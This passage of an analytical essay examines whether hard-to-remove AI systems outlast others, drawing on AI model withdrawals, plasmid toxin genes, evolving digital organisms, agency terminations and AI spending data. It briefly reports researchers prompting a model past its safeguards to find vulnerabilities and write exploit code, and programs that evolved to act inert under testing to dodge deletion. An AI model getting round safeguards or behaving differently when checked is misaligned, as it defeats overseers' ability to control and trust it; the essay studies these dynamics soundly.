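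Developers who used GPT models only to chat about code could add a key and carry on much as before, but the key doesn't work with autocomplete, background agents or Cursor's automations. The disruption from losing OpenAI's models therefore depended on how deeply a developer had built them into everyday work, as Kim's counts of changed code would suggest. There are no published figures on how many people chose each option, and in October the proposed date had not yet arrived.

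All three options keep the developer in Cursor. Cursor makes each model easy to replace, while the user's settings, habits and projects presumably stay with the tool. Counting only models would make this look like an easy removal, even though the product around the model survived and may itself be difficult to remove. The case doesn't show how hard Cursor would be to give up, since nobody tried to make its users leave.

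### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would disable both models for everyone, although it disagreed with the order. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

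The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested the method and found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and general access returned on 1 July.

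Customers could still use Anthropic's other models throughout, so the obvious substitute was an older Claude. The same model then returned with a new classifier that flags more harmless coding requests, and blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and prompt warning of serious ways around their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

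Fable 5's return is not a sign that it was hard to remove. It had been on sale for three days, too short a time for customers to build much around it. The government relented after Anthropic changed the safeguards and the two sides had talked, and there is no evidence that customers' dependence played a part. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as commercially costly, but a supplier would lose sales from withdrawing any popular model, whether or not customers could easily replace it.

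The suspension shows how quickly a supplier can remove a model, without any customer's agreement, when it runs the model on its own computers or through partners it can instruct. It is also the closest thing to a real test of the sudden loss that executives in the Zapier survey feared, but it is a weak test because Fable 5 was new and its predecessors stayed available. We would learn much more from an overnight suspension of a model that firms had used for two years.

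### Withdrawals that don't make the news

These four cases became news because people fought over them or a government stepped in. On the day GPT-4o left ChatGPT, OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. OpenAI gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o in its notice. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists more models being withdrawn from the API, including GPT-4 Turbo and o1. The list also includes models that customers had fine-tuned, which took the most work to move away from in Kim's sample. Anyone judging from GPT-4o alone would greatly overestimate how often users resist withdrawals.

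Publicised cases also leave out systems that were kept because of the cost of replacing them. An insurer that keeps its claims system for this reason has no withdrawal to announce, yet such decisions would make hard-to-remove systems last. Without knowing how many of these cases there are, and how many of the easiest removals also go unpublicised, we can't tell which omission matters more.

Whether a system seems removable also depends on when it is observed. In September 2025 OpenAI seemed unable to withdraw GPT-4o, but by April 2026 the model was gone from every ChatGPT plan. A delay still lowers the removal rate, but a six-month delay is very different from keeping a system indefinitely.

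These cases are also difficult to apply the argument to because it is about hosts that keep some systems and drop others, and only the Defense Department was a host removing a system from its own work. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from individual subscribers on one day, however attached each of them was, and Anthropic did the same to every Fable 5 customer under the government's order. Such a withdrawal doesn't favour systems that are hard for customers to remove over easy ones, unless the supplier makes exceptions, as OpenAI did for some organisations. But it leaves in place whatever has built up around the model, which the successor may inherit.

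| System | Who wanted it out | What resisted | How long it took | What replaced it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI, the supplier | Subscribers' protest | 190 days from first to final removal, and seven weeks more in some organisations | GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Some API versions, until scheduled end dates, and the #keep4o campaign |
| Claude in the Defense Department | The department, the host | Its own need for a transition, and Anthropic's lawsuits | About eight months | No replacement named in its statement | Claude in other agencies, and the possibility of appeal |
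| OpenAI's models in Cursor | OpenAI, the supplier | Very little | 76 days' notice, to a proposed date of 12 November 2026 | Claude, Grok and other models | Cursor itself, and OpenAI's models for users with their own key or Codex |
| Claude Fable 5 | The US government | Anthropic's objections | Shutdown announced the same day; controls lifted after 18 days | Older Claude models | The same model, with a stricter classifier |

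## Evidence from bacteria, digital organisms, government agencies and software

Four withdrawals can't show whether hosts keep hard-to-remove AI systems longer than easily removed ones, and no record of AI deployments is long enough to settle the question. However, researchers have tracked the survival of small rings of DNA in bacteria, self-copying computer programs and US federal agencies, and have measured how many other programs depend on each piece of Linux software. None of these cases involves an organisation choosing AI systems, so how well each result applies to AI systems depends on what varied and what counted as removal in that case.

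### Plasmids that poison the cells that lose them

A plasmid is a small piece of DNA, usually a ring, that is separate from a bacterium's chromosome and copies itself independently. When the cell divides, one daughter cell can end up with no copies. If n copies are divided at random, the chance of this is 2^(1−n) (Dewan and Uecker, 2023, *A mathematician's guide to plasmids*), which is one in eight for four copies and about one in 500,000 for twenty. A plasmid with only a few copies per cell therefore needs something other than random division to stay in a growing culture.

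Some plasmids carry a pair of genes, one for a toxin and one for its antidote. A cell with the plasmid makes both and is unharmed. The antidote breaks down faster than the toxin, and a daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid can't replace it. The leftover toxin then kills the cell or stops it growing. Biologists call this post-segregational killing, or plasmid addiction. It is an extreme example of removal causing harm, and the harm is built in because every copy of the plasmid carries both genes.

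Gerdes, Rasmussen and Molin (1986), in *Unique type of plasmid maintenance function*, found a toxin gene and its antidote gene on a plasmid called R1. They named the toxin gene *hok*, for host killing, and the antidote gene *sok*, for suppressor of killing. They put the pair into another plasmid that couldn't copy itself at certain temperatures and grew the bacteria at one of those temperatures. The plasmid lasted significantly longer in the culture with the pair than without it. Many of the cells that had lost the plasmid were no longer viable and had the distorted shape that the toxin causes.

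Researchers have since disagreed about whether the toxin kills cells. *hok* was the second toxin gene of this kind that biologists found. The first, identified in 1983 on a plasmid called F, appeared to stop cells dividing, according to *Type II Toxin-Antitoxin Systems* (2020). *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* (2018) argues that Gerdes and colleagues had little evidence of death at realistic doses of the toxin. *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems* (2024) defends the idea of addiction, so the question remains open. Even if the toxin only stops growth, a cell that loses the plasmid still falls behind its neighbours, though the disadvantage is smaller and the cell may recover.

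#### Where the benefit comes from

The toxin kills cells that lose the plasmid but doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose 100 cells that carry a plasmid all divide, and ten of the 200 daughters fail to inherit it. Without the toxin, 190 of the 200 living cells carry the plasmid, a share of 95%. With the toxin, the ten die and all 190 living cells carry it, a share of 100%. As with the AI systems whose hosts left every vacancy empty, the share rises but the number doesn't. Dewan and Uecker make this point and say that both experiments and models support it. The killing helps the plasmid only if its carriers get the food or space that the dead cells would have used.

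*The coevolution of toxin and antitoxin genes* (Rankin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that Cooper and Heinemann published in 2000. They compared two plasmids that were identical except that one carried a toxin and its antidote. The plasmid with the toxin declined relative to the other when the two lived in separate lines of cells and couldn't move between them, but it completely displaced the other when both started in the same cells.

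The reversal happens because closely related plasmids can't share a cell for long. They use the same system to regulate their number of copies, so cell division soon sorts them into different daughters. A daughter that gets only the toxin plasmid survives, but one that gets only the rival has lost the toxin plasmid, so the toxin kills it and the rival dies with it. In Cooper and Heinemann's work, the genes therefore helped the plasmid when it competed with a rival, but were a handicap in cell lines without one.

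Rankin and colleagues express the condition for the genes to spread as

r × L > c

Here L is the rate at which cells lose the plasmid, and c is the growth a cell gives up to make the toxin and antidote. The value of r is 1 if another carrier of the toxin plasmid always replaces a dead cell, as when relatives live packed together, and 0 if the replacement comes at random from the whole population. In their example L is 0.0003 an hour and c is 0.0001, so r has to exceed one third for the toxin and antidote genes to spread. They spread when r is 0.75 and die out when it is 0.1. But when two incompatible plasmids share a cell, L rises to about 0.5 an hour, and an r of just over 0.0002 is enough.

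An earlier theoretical analysis by Mongold concluded that a rare toxin pair would not spread through competition between plasmids unless the plasmid also carried genes useful to the cell or moved easily between cells. Later modelling by Mochizuki and colleagues found that a rare pair could spread if cells mostly stayed near their relatives, so the result depends heavily on which cells are neighbours.

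#### Retention against rival ways of lasting

Effe, Santer and colleagues (2025), in *The combination of active partitioning and toxin-antitoxin systems*, ran the same kind of contest with several plasmid designs. They put two plasmids into the same bacteria, stopped selecting for either, and counted which cells carried which at the end. On its own, the basic plasmid disappeared from about 7–8% of cells at each transfer to fresh medium. They gave some plasmids the *hok* and *sok* genes, some a partitioning system (which moves copies into opposite halves of a cell before it divides), and some both.

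Each addition made the basic plasmid about as durable as a naturally stable version, which disappeared from fewer than 1% of cells per transfer. In direct competition, the plasmid with the toxin beat both the basic plasmid and the one with partitioning, but did slightly worse than the naturally stable one. The plasmid with both additions did best overall.

The victory over partitioning is surprising if the toxin's function is to retain the plasmid. *Plasmid co-infection* (2022) reports that toxin pairs make plasmids 2.5 to 100 times more stable, depending on the bacterial strain, but can be up to 100 times less effective than partitioning systems. Toxins that are mediocre at retention but strong in direct competition fit Cooper and Heinemann's account. Sünderhauf, Ringger and colleagues (2026) take the same view, describing toxin pairs as common competitive mechanisms in *CRISPR-Cas is beneficial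 in plasmid competition, but limited by competitor toxin–antitoxin activity*.

A plasmid can also persist without a toxin. In *Intracellular Competitions Reveal Determinants of Plasmid Evolutionary Success* (2020), two plasmids competed, neither of which harmed cells that lost it. At the end, the plasmid that cells inherited reliably was present in 28 of 35 populations, and the unstable one was present in 10.

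Some bacteria can also survive losing the plasmid because they carry an antidote gene on their own chromosome. *Toxin-Antitoxin Systems as Multilevel Interaction Systems* (2014) calls this anti-addiction, and explains that it should favour plasmids whose toxins the chromosome's antidote doesn't recognise. In the model by Rankin and colleagues, resistance can set off a cycle in which toxin plasmids spread, resistant cells replace the vulnerable ones, and plasmids that lack the toxin and burden cells less then replace the toxin plasmids. Similarly, an insurer that keeps its raw claims history in a plain format can drop its AI system without losing its records. An AI system then gains less from storing the insurer's records in a proprietary format.

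#### How far the comparison goes

A bacterium loses a plasmid by accident, and the toxin then kills the cell. A host organisation, by contrast, foresees the harm that removing its AI system would do and keeps the system to avoid it. The closest match to a cell killed this way would be a firm that dropped an AI system it depended on, went bankrupt as a result, and lost its customers to firms that had kept theirs. That would be selection among firms, and it would require removal to do far more damage than the weeks of mistakes that most hosts would expect.

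The contest inside one cell is more instructive. An insurer that buys a competitor might end up with two claims systems of equal quality. It needs only one, and it will tend to drop the one whose removal breaks less. The hard-to-remove system gains because its rival is dropped, as the toxin plasmid did in Cooper and Heinemann's experiment. But bacteria inherit this advantage much more strongly. A toxin gene works in any new cell that isn't resistant to it, whereas the reports that staff have built around a claims system don't move with it to another office.

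### Digital organisms that got past a deletion rule

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. In one, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations, cope with harmful mutations. For this he needed to stop their copying speed from improving, so he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

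Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They looked inert in the test and so were not removed, but in the main population they copied faster than their ancestors. Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so one that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

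The organisms had no intentions, but they varied in how they behaved during the test. Ofria's rule deleted the mutants that showed their speed there, so it favoured mutants that were fast only outside the test, which defeated its purpose. The case resembles an organisation choosing AI systems in that a person designed the rule, wanted the opposite result and took some time to work out what was going wrong.

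The trait that evolved is different, though, because the organisms became hard to identify as fast copiers but no harder to delete. The AI equivalent is a system that only appears useful in a budget review, a trait on Hendrycks's list, rather than one that is expensive to replace. The process also needed a fixed automatic rule and many generations, and few firms put their AI systems through either. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often selection defeats such a rule.

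### Federal agencies that end and agencies that last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 27 of the 175 agencies in the federal executive departments in 1923, or about 15%, had gone by 1973. He was testing the idea, once held by many political scientists, that federal agencies are close to immortal.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), a later study by the political scientist David Lewis, gave a very different picture. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, which has an appendix of agencies that no longer exist. He counted 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

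Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman built his sample. He listed the agencies that existed in 1923 and those that existed in 1973, so an agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appears on neither list. Of the 421 agencies on the two lists, the 246 that were new since 1923 were included only because they still existed in 1973, so none of them could count as a death. The agencies on the 1923 list had already survived to that date, and some of the most fragile had presumably disappeared before then. Kaufman also covered only executive departments, and Lewis cites research suggesting that agencies there may last longer than independent ones.

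Yearly rates make the two counts easier to compare. The 426 agencies account for 6,550 agency-years, where an agency-year is one agency in one calendar year. The rate in the right-hand column is the 251 terminations divided by 6,550.

| | Agencies that existed in 1923 | Agencies created 1946–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 175 | 426 |
| Terminated | 27 (15%) | 251 (59%) |
| Rough yearly removal rate | 0.3% | 3.8% |

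The second rate is more than ten times the first. Both are far below the invented rates of 10% and 30% in the model of AI systems that are hard or easy to remove. Some of the difference between the first two rates may be real, since agencies created after 1946 could be less durable than earlier ones. Lewis can't rule this out, but he warns that people tend to remember the old agencies that still exist and forget the ones that don't, such as the US Shipping Board.

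The definition of removal matters as much as the sample. Lewis treats an agency as terminated if it ended along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Under this definition, the work of many terminated agencies continued elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions. In the same period the National Biological Service lost its independence, and most of its staff and functions moved to the United States Geological Survey. Similarly, if a firm replaced the model behind its claims system every year but never went back to sorting claims by hand, the yearly removal rate would be 100% for models and zero for automated sorting.

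#### What made agencies harder to end

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as agencies created by executive action. Ending a statutory agency takes an act of Congress, while the executive branch can close the others by itself. Of the results from these four populations, this one comes closest to directly measuring how difficulty of removal lowers the removal rate. If new agencies only replaced old ones, and half of the new ones were statutory, a twofold difference in the rate of ending would eventually make two thirds of existing agencies statutory.

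The twofold gap may not be due entirely to how hard the agencies are to remove. Statutory agencies are also better placed to win the support of legislators on the committees that oversee and fund them, and Congress may pass laws to create the agencies it values most. Kaufman had found no difference between the two types. Another reason for doubt is that large agencies should be harder to end, because more people depend on them, but Lewis found no clear effect of size, which he measured by whether an agency had a separate line in the federal budget.

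The political scientist Daniel Carpenter reanalyzed part of Kaufman's data and found that the risk of termination neither rose nor fell steadily as agencies aged. If agencies became harder to remove with age, the risk should have fallen. Even a steady fall wouldn't have proved this, though, because the weakest agencies tend to be terminated early, leaving a sturdier group behind.

An agency's survival depended heavily on who was in power. Lewis estimates that its yearly risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president came from the party opposed to that of the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House as when control was divided. In the early 1950s both parties agreed that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, had a flawed lending policy, but the Democrats mainly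 wanted to reorganise it while the Republicans wanted to abolish it. The agency was presumably just as hard to remove whichever party was judging it. Likewise, a new chief executive may drop an AI system that a predecessor championed, accepting difficulties the predecessor would not have accepted.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) begins from the premise that ending an agency is costly because it is irreversible and because replacing one agency with another is expensive. An insurer hesitates to replace its claims system for similar reasons. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) considers a close parallel to the argument about AI. Congress sometimes designs agencies to be insulated from the president. If the agencies that persist are also the ones most immune to presidential direction, presidents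 could gradually lose the ability to manage the executive branch, even though no single decision was meant to have that effect.

Federal agencies resemble AI systems in that people with budgets and alternatives decide whether to keep them. But politicians often deliberately make agencies hard to remove, to protect policies from their successors. Agencies also have staff and political allies who will campaign for them. GPT-4o had such supporters too, but an ordinary claims system has few. A government that keeps a poor agency also doesn't lose customers to a better-run rival. These data show little sign of copying, so they bear on the premise that hosts drop hard-to-remove systems less often but provide almost no evidence about inheritance.

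#### Selection for organisations that don't change

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that selection among organisations tends to favour inert ones. They reasoned that customers, investors and staff value reliability, meaning that an organisation delivers much the same quality each time, and accountability, meaning that it can explain what it did with its resources and why. An organisation can offer these only if it reproduces its structure from day to day, with the same routines and lines of authority. Whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change, so although nobody wanted inertia, the organisations that survive because people can rely on them are mostly inert.

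Hannan and Freeman call an organisation inert if it reorganises much more slowly than conditions around it change. They also argue that trying to change an organisation's core, such as its goals or main technology, temporarily raises its risk of failure, because people have to learn new routines and outsiders lose confidence.

If the argument also applies to AI, systems could become hard to remove by a different route. Suppose an insurer wants the same claim to get the same decision every time. It keeps the system that decides consistently, fixes its prompts and writes procedures around how it behaves. Like Price's prospector, who collected silver while looking for gold, the insurer chose its systems for dependability and after some years has ones that are also difficult to replace.

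The match is loose because Hannan and Freeman write about how hard it is to change an organisation from within, and a very inert company may be quite easy to close. Their argument is also theoretical, and Lewis's data can't show whether inert agencies outlast adaptable ones, because an agency that adapted so thoroughly that it changed its name, location and functions would count as terminated.

### Software that other software needs

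*Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems* (Pang and Maslov, 2013) uses installation counts for 192,392 software packages on 2,047,796 computers. The counts come from the "popularity contest" project, which records the packages installed on participating computers running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. A package may be a complete program or a library of code that other programs use. The paper also maps which packages need which others, in a network of 33,473 packages. A package's dependents are the ones that need it, directly or through a chain of other packages.

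Packages with more dependents were installed on more computers. The rank correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings are identical. Most packages were rare, but a small group, including the programming language Python and the file compressor gzip, were on nearly every machine.

Pang and Maslov explain the link by how installation works. When someone installs the Firefox browser, the computer also installs every package Firefox depends on, directly or indirectly. If each user picked one package at random from a catalogue of 100, and 20 of those packages depended on a certain library, about a fifth of users would get the library. Real users don't pick at random, and the correlation rose to 0.8 when the researchers adjusted the assumed popularity of each package.

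They also built a model of how such a network grows. Each new package depends on about two existing ones, chosen at random. All packages are equal in quality, and none is ever removed. Even so, a few packages come to support almost all the others, roughly √N in a network of N packages, or about 100 in 10,000. These tend to be the oldest, since later packages have had the most time to come to depend on them. With 10,000 packages, the model fitted the Linux data very well. A package can therefore become widely depended on because it was early, without anyone keeping it longer than the others.

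The same pattern appears in the genes of 529 kinds of bacteria, with metabolic enzymes as the components. Enzymes that more other enzymes depend on tend to occur in more species, although the correlation is weaker, at 0.30. The pattern seems able to arise whether engineers choose the dependencies, as in Linux, or evolution produces them, as in bacteria.

Pang and Maslov's data have a serious gap on the question of removal, because they include a single count of installed packages and no record of what users had deleted. A package could be common because other packages bring it in, because users hesitate to delete it, or because developers prefer to build on packages that most people already have. Only users' hesitation to delete is retention, and a single count can't separate it from the other two causes. Comparing the same computers a few years apart would help, since it would show whether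 packages with many dependents disappear less often.

In other ways software is a close comparison. People choose programs and can delete them, and dependents can be counted, much as one could count the reports and databases that rely on an insurer's claims system. A library also becomes harder to remove as more programs depend on it, because uninstalling it normally removes those programs too. But most users never chose the library, and a firm can likewise acquire an AI model by buying a customer-service product built on it. If firms acquire AI models this way, those that many products rely on would be copied more often as well as dropped less often, and the mathematical model that assumes equal copying rates would understate how fast the trait spreads.

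Unlike a claims system copied to a new office, a library installed on a new computer because Firefox needs it is hard to remove from the start, because Firefox is there too. Products built on one supplier's model would bring the same kind of dependence to every customer. However, little more than a name and an interface may persist. If the maintainers of a Linux library rewrite its code completely but other programs can still use it in the same way, an installation count will show the same package on the same two million computers.

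## How quickly models, products and suppliers are replaced

The insurer's claims system became hard to remove over several years, as engineers built reports on top of it and staff forgot how to sort claims. Sceptics can reply that hardly any AI model lasts that long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at just over three months.

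Suppliers can also rise quickly. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, publishes a monthly index of the AI suppliers its customers pay. The index covers more than 50,000 American businesses, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The share paying Anthropic quadrupled in a year to 34.4% in April 2026, ahead of OpenAI's 32.3%. Jev, a specialised model from a much smaller company called TypeSafe AI, reached 1% business adoption within a month, according to Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says in Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that he has never seen a software industry so dynamic.

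If each new AI model erased the removal cost that had built up around the old one, the sceptics would clearly be right. In the mathematical model where hosts fill every vacancy by copying, resetting a sixth of systems each year is enough to eliminate the trait, and hosts that changed AI models every 16 months would reset three quarters of their systems each year. But the insurer can change the AI model inside its claims system without changing the reports, databases or staff, so the sceptics' case depends on what is replaced.

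### Model versions

OpenAI set 23 July 2026 as the last day in its API for 18 model versions (*Deprecation notice*). Eleven of them have a full date in their names. Judging by those dates, they were between nine and a half and 19 months old at shutdown, with a median age of 16 months. A second batch, due to end on 23 October, contains much older models, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which will have lasted 40 and 33 months.

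A shutdown list can't establish that models are now retired sooner, even though these figures seem to show it. A version released in 2025 can appear on a list for 2026 only if it was short-lived, because any long-lived versions from 2025 are still running. Kaufman's count of federal agencies had the opposite bias, because it left out agencies that were created and abolished between his two lists.

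Hosts can also keep using a model long after it loses the lead on a capabilities index. GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, but OpenAI planned to keep serving that 2023 version for another 32 months. An insurer that was happy with it in 2024 could have ignored all 17 changes of leader.

OpenAI removes model versions from ChatGPT sooner than from the API. It kept offering GPT-5.1 to developers after removing it from ChatGPT in March 2026, and under the July list the chat version has another four months. According to it-daily's *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints*, OpenAI gave subscribers 90 days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, and it removed the models to free computing capacity for its newest systems. OpenAI's costs determined these dates far more than how hard any one customer would find it to switch.

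Suppliers often switch business customers to new models. OpenAI automatically moves all its enterprise and education workspaces to its newest models, and expects customers to update their Custom GPTs while they still have temporary access to the older ones. A Custom GPT can therefore remain in use after the model it was written for has been withdrawn.

### What an upgrade leaves in place

When the insurer's supplier replaces one version with the next, engineers may have to adjust some prompts, which is much less work than rebuilding a payments feed. Removing the whole system would cost the insurer about as much after the upgrade as before.

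The upgrade does reduce the expected gain from switching, which the replacement rule compares with the removal cost. In the earlier example, the insurer's expected gain from moving to the best rival grew by $200,000 a year, so with a removal cost of $300,000 the insurer switched after 18 months. Now suppose the supplier releases a new version every 16 months, and each new version is as good as the best rival. Just before an upgrade, the expected gain has reached about $267,000, which is less than the removal cost. The upgrade then returns it to zero, so the insurer never switches. If the removal cost were $50,000, the insurer would still switch after three months, before the first upgrade.

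So frequent new versions can widen the difference between hard-to-remove and easy-to-remove systems, the opposite of what the sceptics expect, but only if the supplier keeps up with its rivals. If each new version closed just half the gap with the best rival, the insurer would leave after 26 months. If the supplier took two years to release a new version, the insurer would already have left at 18 months.

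Retiring the old version works against the supplier, because the insurer then has to do some work whichever model it chooses. Say that testing the new version and adjusting the prompts costs $60,000. Leaving for a rival then costs only $240,000 more than staying. If the new version were no better than the old one, the insurer would leave at the retirement date, two months earlier than it otherwise would. At a retirement, then, the insurer should compare the rival with the supplier's new version, and count only the extra cost of leaving:

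H × (rival's advantage over the new version) > C − cost of the upgrade

For most systems, upgrading to the supplier's next model takes little work, so a retirement changes little. Fine-tuned models, which took the most code to move in Kim's sample, are the exception. A host that has to repeat the fine-tuning for its supplier's next model could often do so for a competitor's model at a similar price. The systems that are hardest to migrate may therefore be the ones whose hosts come closest to a fresh choice of supplier when a model is retired. This would apply only to the fine-tuning, since anything staff had built around the model would still tie the host to its supplier.

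Hosts can also make it easier to compare models. Ramp's announcement of a router that passes developers' requests to different models describes the work that each new release requires. A team calls the new model, replays its old prompts, compares quality, speed and cost, and decides whether to change the live system. Ramp profits if developers find this tiresome, but the description is plausible. A team that has written such a test for its own supplier's new version can run it on a rival's model with little extra effort. Few of the code changes Kim found added any testing, so most hosts probably have no way to compare models when theirs is retired.

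### How often customers leave a supplier

Changing suppliers is a much better test of how hard a system is to remove than upgrading is, because the host loses the stored history and connections that it can't take along. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. If every customer were equally likely to cancel and the rate stayed the same, 39% would leave within a year, compared with the 30% assumed in the mathematical model for easy-to-remove systems.

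An average of 4% could still hide a large difference between customers. Suppose half of a supplier's customers have built a lot around its models and leave at 1% a month, while the other half use them casually and leave at 7%. After a year, 89% of the first half remain but only 42% of the second, so customers who are hard to dislodge make up about two thirds of the total, up from half. The overall rate of leaving has fallen from 4% to about 3%. Ramp's single figure is as consistent with this case as with one in which all customers are alike. Breaking the rate down by how long customers had been paying and how many connections they had built would help to tell the two apart.

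Consumers leave much faster. In October 2026, the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao released a working paper on American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, reports that between 20% and 45% of paying customers were still with their provider after a year, depending on the provider. The data covered payments by 82 million people, of whom 2.9% paid for at least one of the services in April 2026. Customers switched more around major model releases, and most had entry-level plans.

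The paper has not been peer reviewed. Yao is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the data, although he states that the company didn't direct the study. Card records also somewhat overstate removal, since people who stop paying may keep using the free version or come back later.

By contrast, CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites PNC Bank data as showing little churn and subscriptions that are "getting stickier". Retention could be rising from a low level, which would explain part of the disagreement, but little churn is inconsistent with losing more than half of all customers in a year. The working paper deserves more weight because it uses a far larger sample and gives actual rates.

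Businesses seem to keep a supplier longer than consumers do, with roughly 61% staying for a year compared with 20% to 45% of consumers. One likely reason is that a firm's AI system is harder to remove, because it is connected to more things than a $20 consumer subscription is. But firms and consumers also differ in how much they gain from AI and how closely they watch the monthly bill, so the comparison is weak evidence that hosts drop hard-to-remove systems less often.

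Contracts don't appear to stop many customers from switching suppliers. Kharazian has asked businesses that signed or saw deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* gives his conclusion that the deals are "not particularly restrictive" and that customers have the stronger negotiating position. This is hearsay from an unknown number of firms, though Kharazian has good access to them.

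Some users stay with a model even on the OpenRouter marketplace, where leaving is unusually easy. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* draws on a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and finds that early users of a model can stay with it longer than people who arrive later. It suggests that early users had a problem no previous model could solve, so they have no reason to leave once a model solves it, while later arrivals are often experimenting and move on to the next release.

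The venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the idea that a good product keeps its users. Still, it says users stay because of quality, and difficulty of removal can't explain much on a service that makes switching so easy.

### What spending data leave out

Kharazian's (2026) *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Switching is unusually easy in coding. Ramp's earlier post, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes the cost of moving between the main suppliers' coding models as minimal. Customer service is closer to the insurer's claims system, because it runs on stored histories and connects to many internal databases. Its share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Most customer service systems in Ramp's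 data are therefore only months old, and the difficulty of removing them, which grows with use, has hardly had time to affect cancellation rates.

Counting businesses also gives equal weight to a casual user that cancels and a firm that has rebuilt its engineering department around one supplier. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of firms account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. These firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with about $16 for the median firm.

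The data are weakest where lock-in is most likely. Google includes its Gemini models in the Workspace office software that many firms already pay for, and Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into its own products. An index of separate payments to AI companies would miss most firms that get AI this way, and Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts Google for this reason. Ramp also suggests that Google and Microsoft have the lock-in that specialist AI suppliers lack. A firm that uses Gemini because it uses Workspace can't drop Google without also changing its email.

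### Several suppliers at once

Ramp concluded that most of the customers Anthropic had gained by January 2026 had added it while keeping OpenAI, rather than leaving OpenAI or choosing Anthropic as their first AI supplier. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and the share of all businesses paying both had doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%.

Anthropic and OpenAI lost customers at nearly the same rate, and Ramp dismissed switching for that reason. But the rates could also be equal if customers were moving in both directions. The growing overlap between the two suppliers' customers is better evidence against switching. In October 2026, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI. The first two shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both.

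In January, Kharazian offered two explanations for businesses buying from two AI suppliers. Different teams may prefer different models, so the company buys both, or businesses may be trying out a second supplier before picking one, in which case the overlap should shrink. The overlap has grown so far, which favours the first explanation. Among consumers, however, Egan and colleagues find that paying for several AI services became less common as each provider's product became able to do more.

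A second supplier makes the first one easier to drop because the firm already has a contract, some trained staff and perhaps a security review in place. Ramp calls customers that use both suppliers "free agents". But if the engineers use one supplier and the claims department uses the other, each department may find it just as hard to switch as before. A firm-wide count of suppliers doesn't show whether their systems could quickly replace each other or do unrelated jobs.

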